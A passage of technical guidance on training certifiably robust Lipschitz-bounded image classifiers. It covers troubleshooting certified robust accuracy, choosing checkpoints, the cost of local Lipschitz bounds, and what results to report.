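| Accuracy at chance level, CRA exactly zero | Invalid numbers (NaN) in the weights | Restart with another seed or a lower learning rate |
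| Low tightness | Loose product bound, or a weak search for the steepest slope | Search longer, then try orthogonal layers, MaxMin or a larger target radius |
| K falling toward zero | Loss favours a constant function | Lower the target radius or raise it gradually |
| K rising steadily | Loss rewards larger scores, or the penalty on K is too weak | Replace plain cross-entropy with a margin loss; in CLL, raise λ |
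| CRA above accuracy under attack | Understated L, mismatched units or a certifier bug | Recompute the norms from above and test the certifier on tied scores |

A CRA near zero despite good accuracy can come from a loose bound as well as from small margins. Accuracy under attack distinguishes the two causes. If the attack succeeds on most images, the margins are small, and if it mostly fails, the bound is loose.

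When accuracy and CRA are both low, training time is the first thing to check. In the comparison by Prach and colleagues, the largest SLL network had an accuracy of 56.7% and a CRA of 38.9% on CIFAR-10 after two hours of training, and 74.3% and 62.3% after 24 hours. If longer training does not help, the gradients may be vanishing. In a network of Sandwich layers, the gradient shrank from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first, and the researchers left the design out of their main results.

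The batch variance is also worth checking. If it collapses across the layers, the scores of different images are similar and the margins are small. Prach and colleagues suspect that this is why layers that can easily act as the identity, such as CPL, SLL and SOC, did best in their tests. Initializing other layers close to the identity may help. If the variance and gradients both look normal, the target is probably too large.

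A rising K can be harmless under CLL. The certified radius is the quantity to watch, and it should keep growing or level off. In a hard-constrained network, the norms of the constrained layers should not change, and any drift above 1 points to a faulty layer.

### Why validation cross-entropy is a poor stopping signal

Many training scripts keep the weights with the lowest cross-entropy on validation images. For a certified network this can select the wrong weights, because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores and penalises confident errors heavily, while CRA does neither.

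A two-class network with K = 10 needs a margin of 2.0 to certify 36/255. If 80% of the validation images have a margin of 1.5 and the rest have a margin of −1, the cross-entropy is 0.42 and the CRA is zero. If these margins later change to 2.5 and −4, the cross-entropy rises to 0.87 and the CRA rises to 80%. The loss rises because the network has become more confident about images it already got wrong, and those images don't count toward CRA in either case.

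Accuracy on unaltered images can also be misleading. In the LipNeXt experiments, it kept rising with network size while CRA fell. The safest signal is CRA at the test radius on validation images, though it is somewhat noisy. With 5,000 images and a CRA of 60%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. When checkpoints differ by less than that, the average certified radius is a useful tie-breaker if wrong predictions count as zero and radii are capped at the target.

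### When a local bound is worth its cost

A global L has to hold everywhere, whereas a local bound has to hold only in a ball around one input. If L_δ is a Lipschitz bound for the ball of radius δ, the certified radius is

min(δ, M / (√2 · L_δ)).

The minimum is necessary because the bound doesn't cover points outside the ball. For example, a margin of 0.2 with a global L of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.07. If the local constant within 36/255 of the image is 0.9, the second term is 0.157, which is larger than 36/255 (about 0.141), so the image is certified at 36/255.

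*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such bounds by finding the range of slopes each neuron's activation can have within the ball. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout has slope 0, and one whose input stays positive has slope 1. The method passes this information from layer to layer and solves a small optimisation problem at each, so the computation grows linearly with depth. For small balls, the bound comes close to the exact slope at the centre. The method is designed for plain feedforward networks, not for convolutional or residual ones.

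The extra computation makes sense for a limited number of important inputs that withstand attacks but narrowly miss the global certificate. Leino and colleagues likewise suggest falling back on more computationally intensive methods when the global bound fails to certify an input. Tobler and colleagues cite median times of up to 7.3 seconds per input for other certification methods on small networks. At 7.3 seconds each, 10,000 test images would take about 20 hours.

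In some networks, a local Lipschitz bound cannot improve on the global one. If every layer is square and orthogonal and the activation is MaxMin, the network preserves length in every direction around almost every input, so its local constant is 1 everywhere, the same as its global constant. A local bound can help much more in soft-constrained ReLU networks.

### What to report

Readers can compare two certified networks fairly only if the report on each contains the following:

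- the norm, the radii, the pixel scale and all preprocessing
- accuracy on unaltered images and CRA at several radii, since a loss can improve one at the expense of another
- how the Lipschitz bound was obtained, with the algorithm, number of iterations, padding and numerical precision, and whether the radius uses one constant or a separate one for each pair of classes
- accuracy under attack, with the attack's settings, and tightness, with the length of the search
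- every setting of the loss, including schedules and the values that the code actually used
- the number of parameters, the hardware, the training time and the number of passes over the data
- the number of real and generated training images, and any outside data behind the generator or filter
- the validation set used for tuning, the number of settings tried for each method, and the spread over several random seeds

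A comparison of losses should also keep the architecture, data and training time the same and tune each loss equally. Baseline figures should be labelled as coming from a new run or an earlier paper. The source matters because the two published CRAs for the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 differ by 4.2 points, more than most of the gains reported in papers on new losses.
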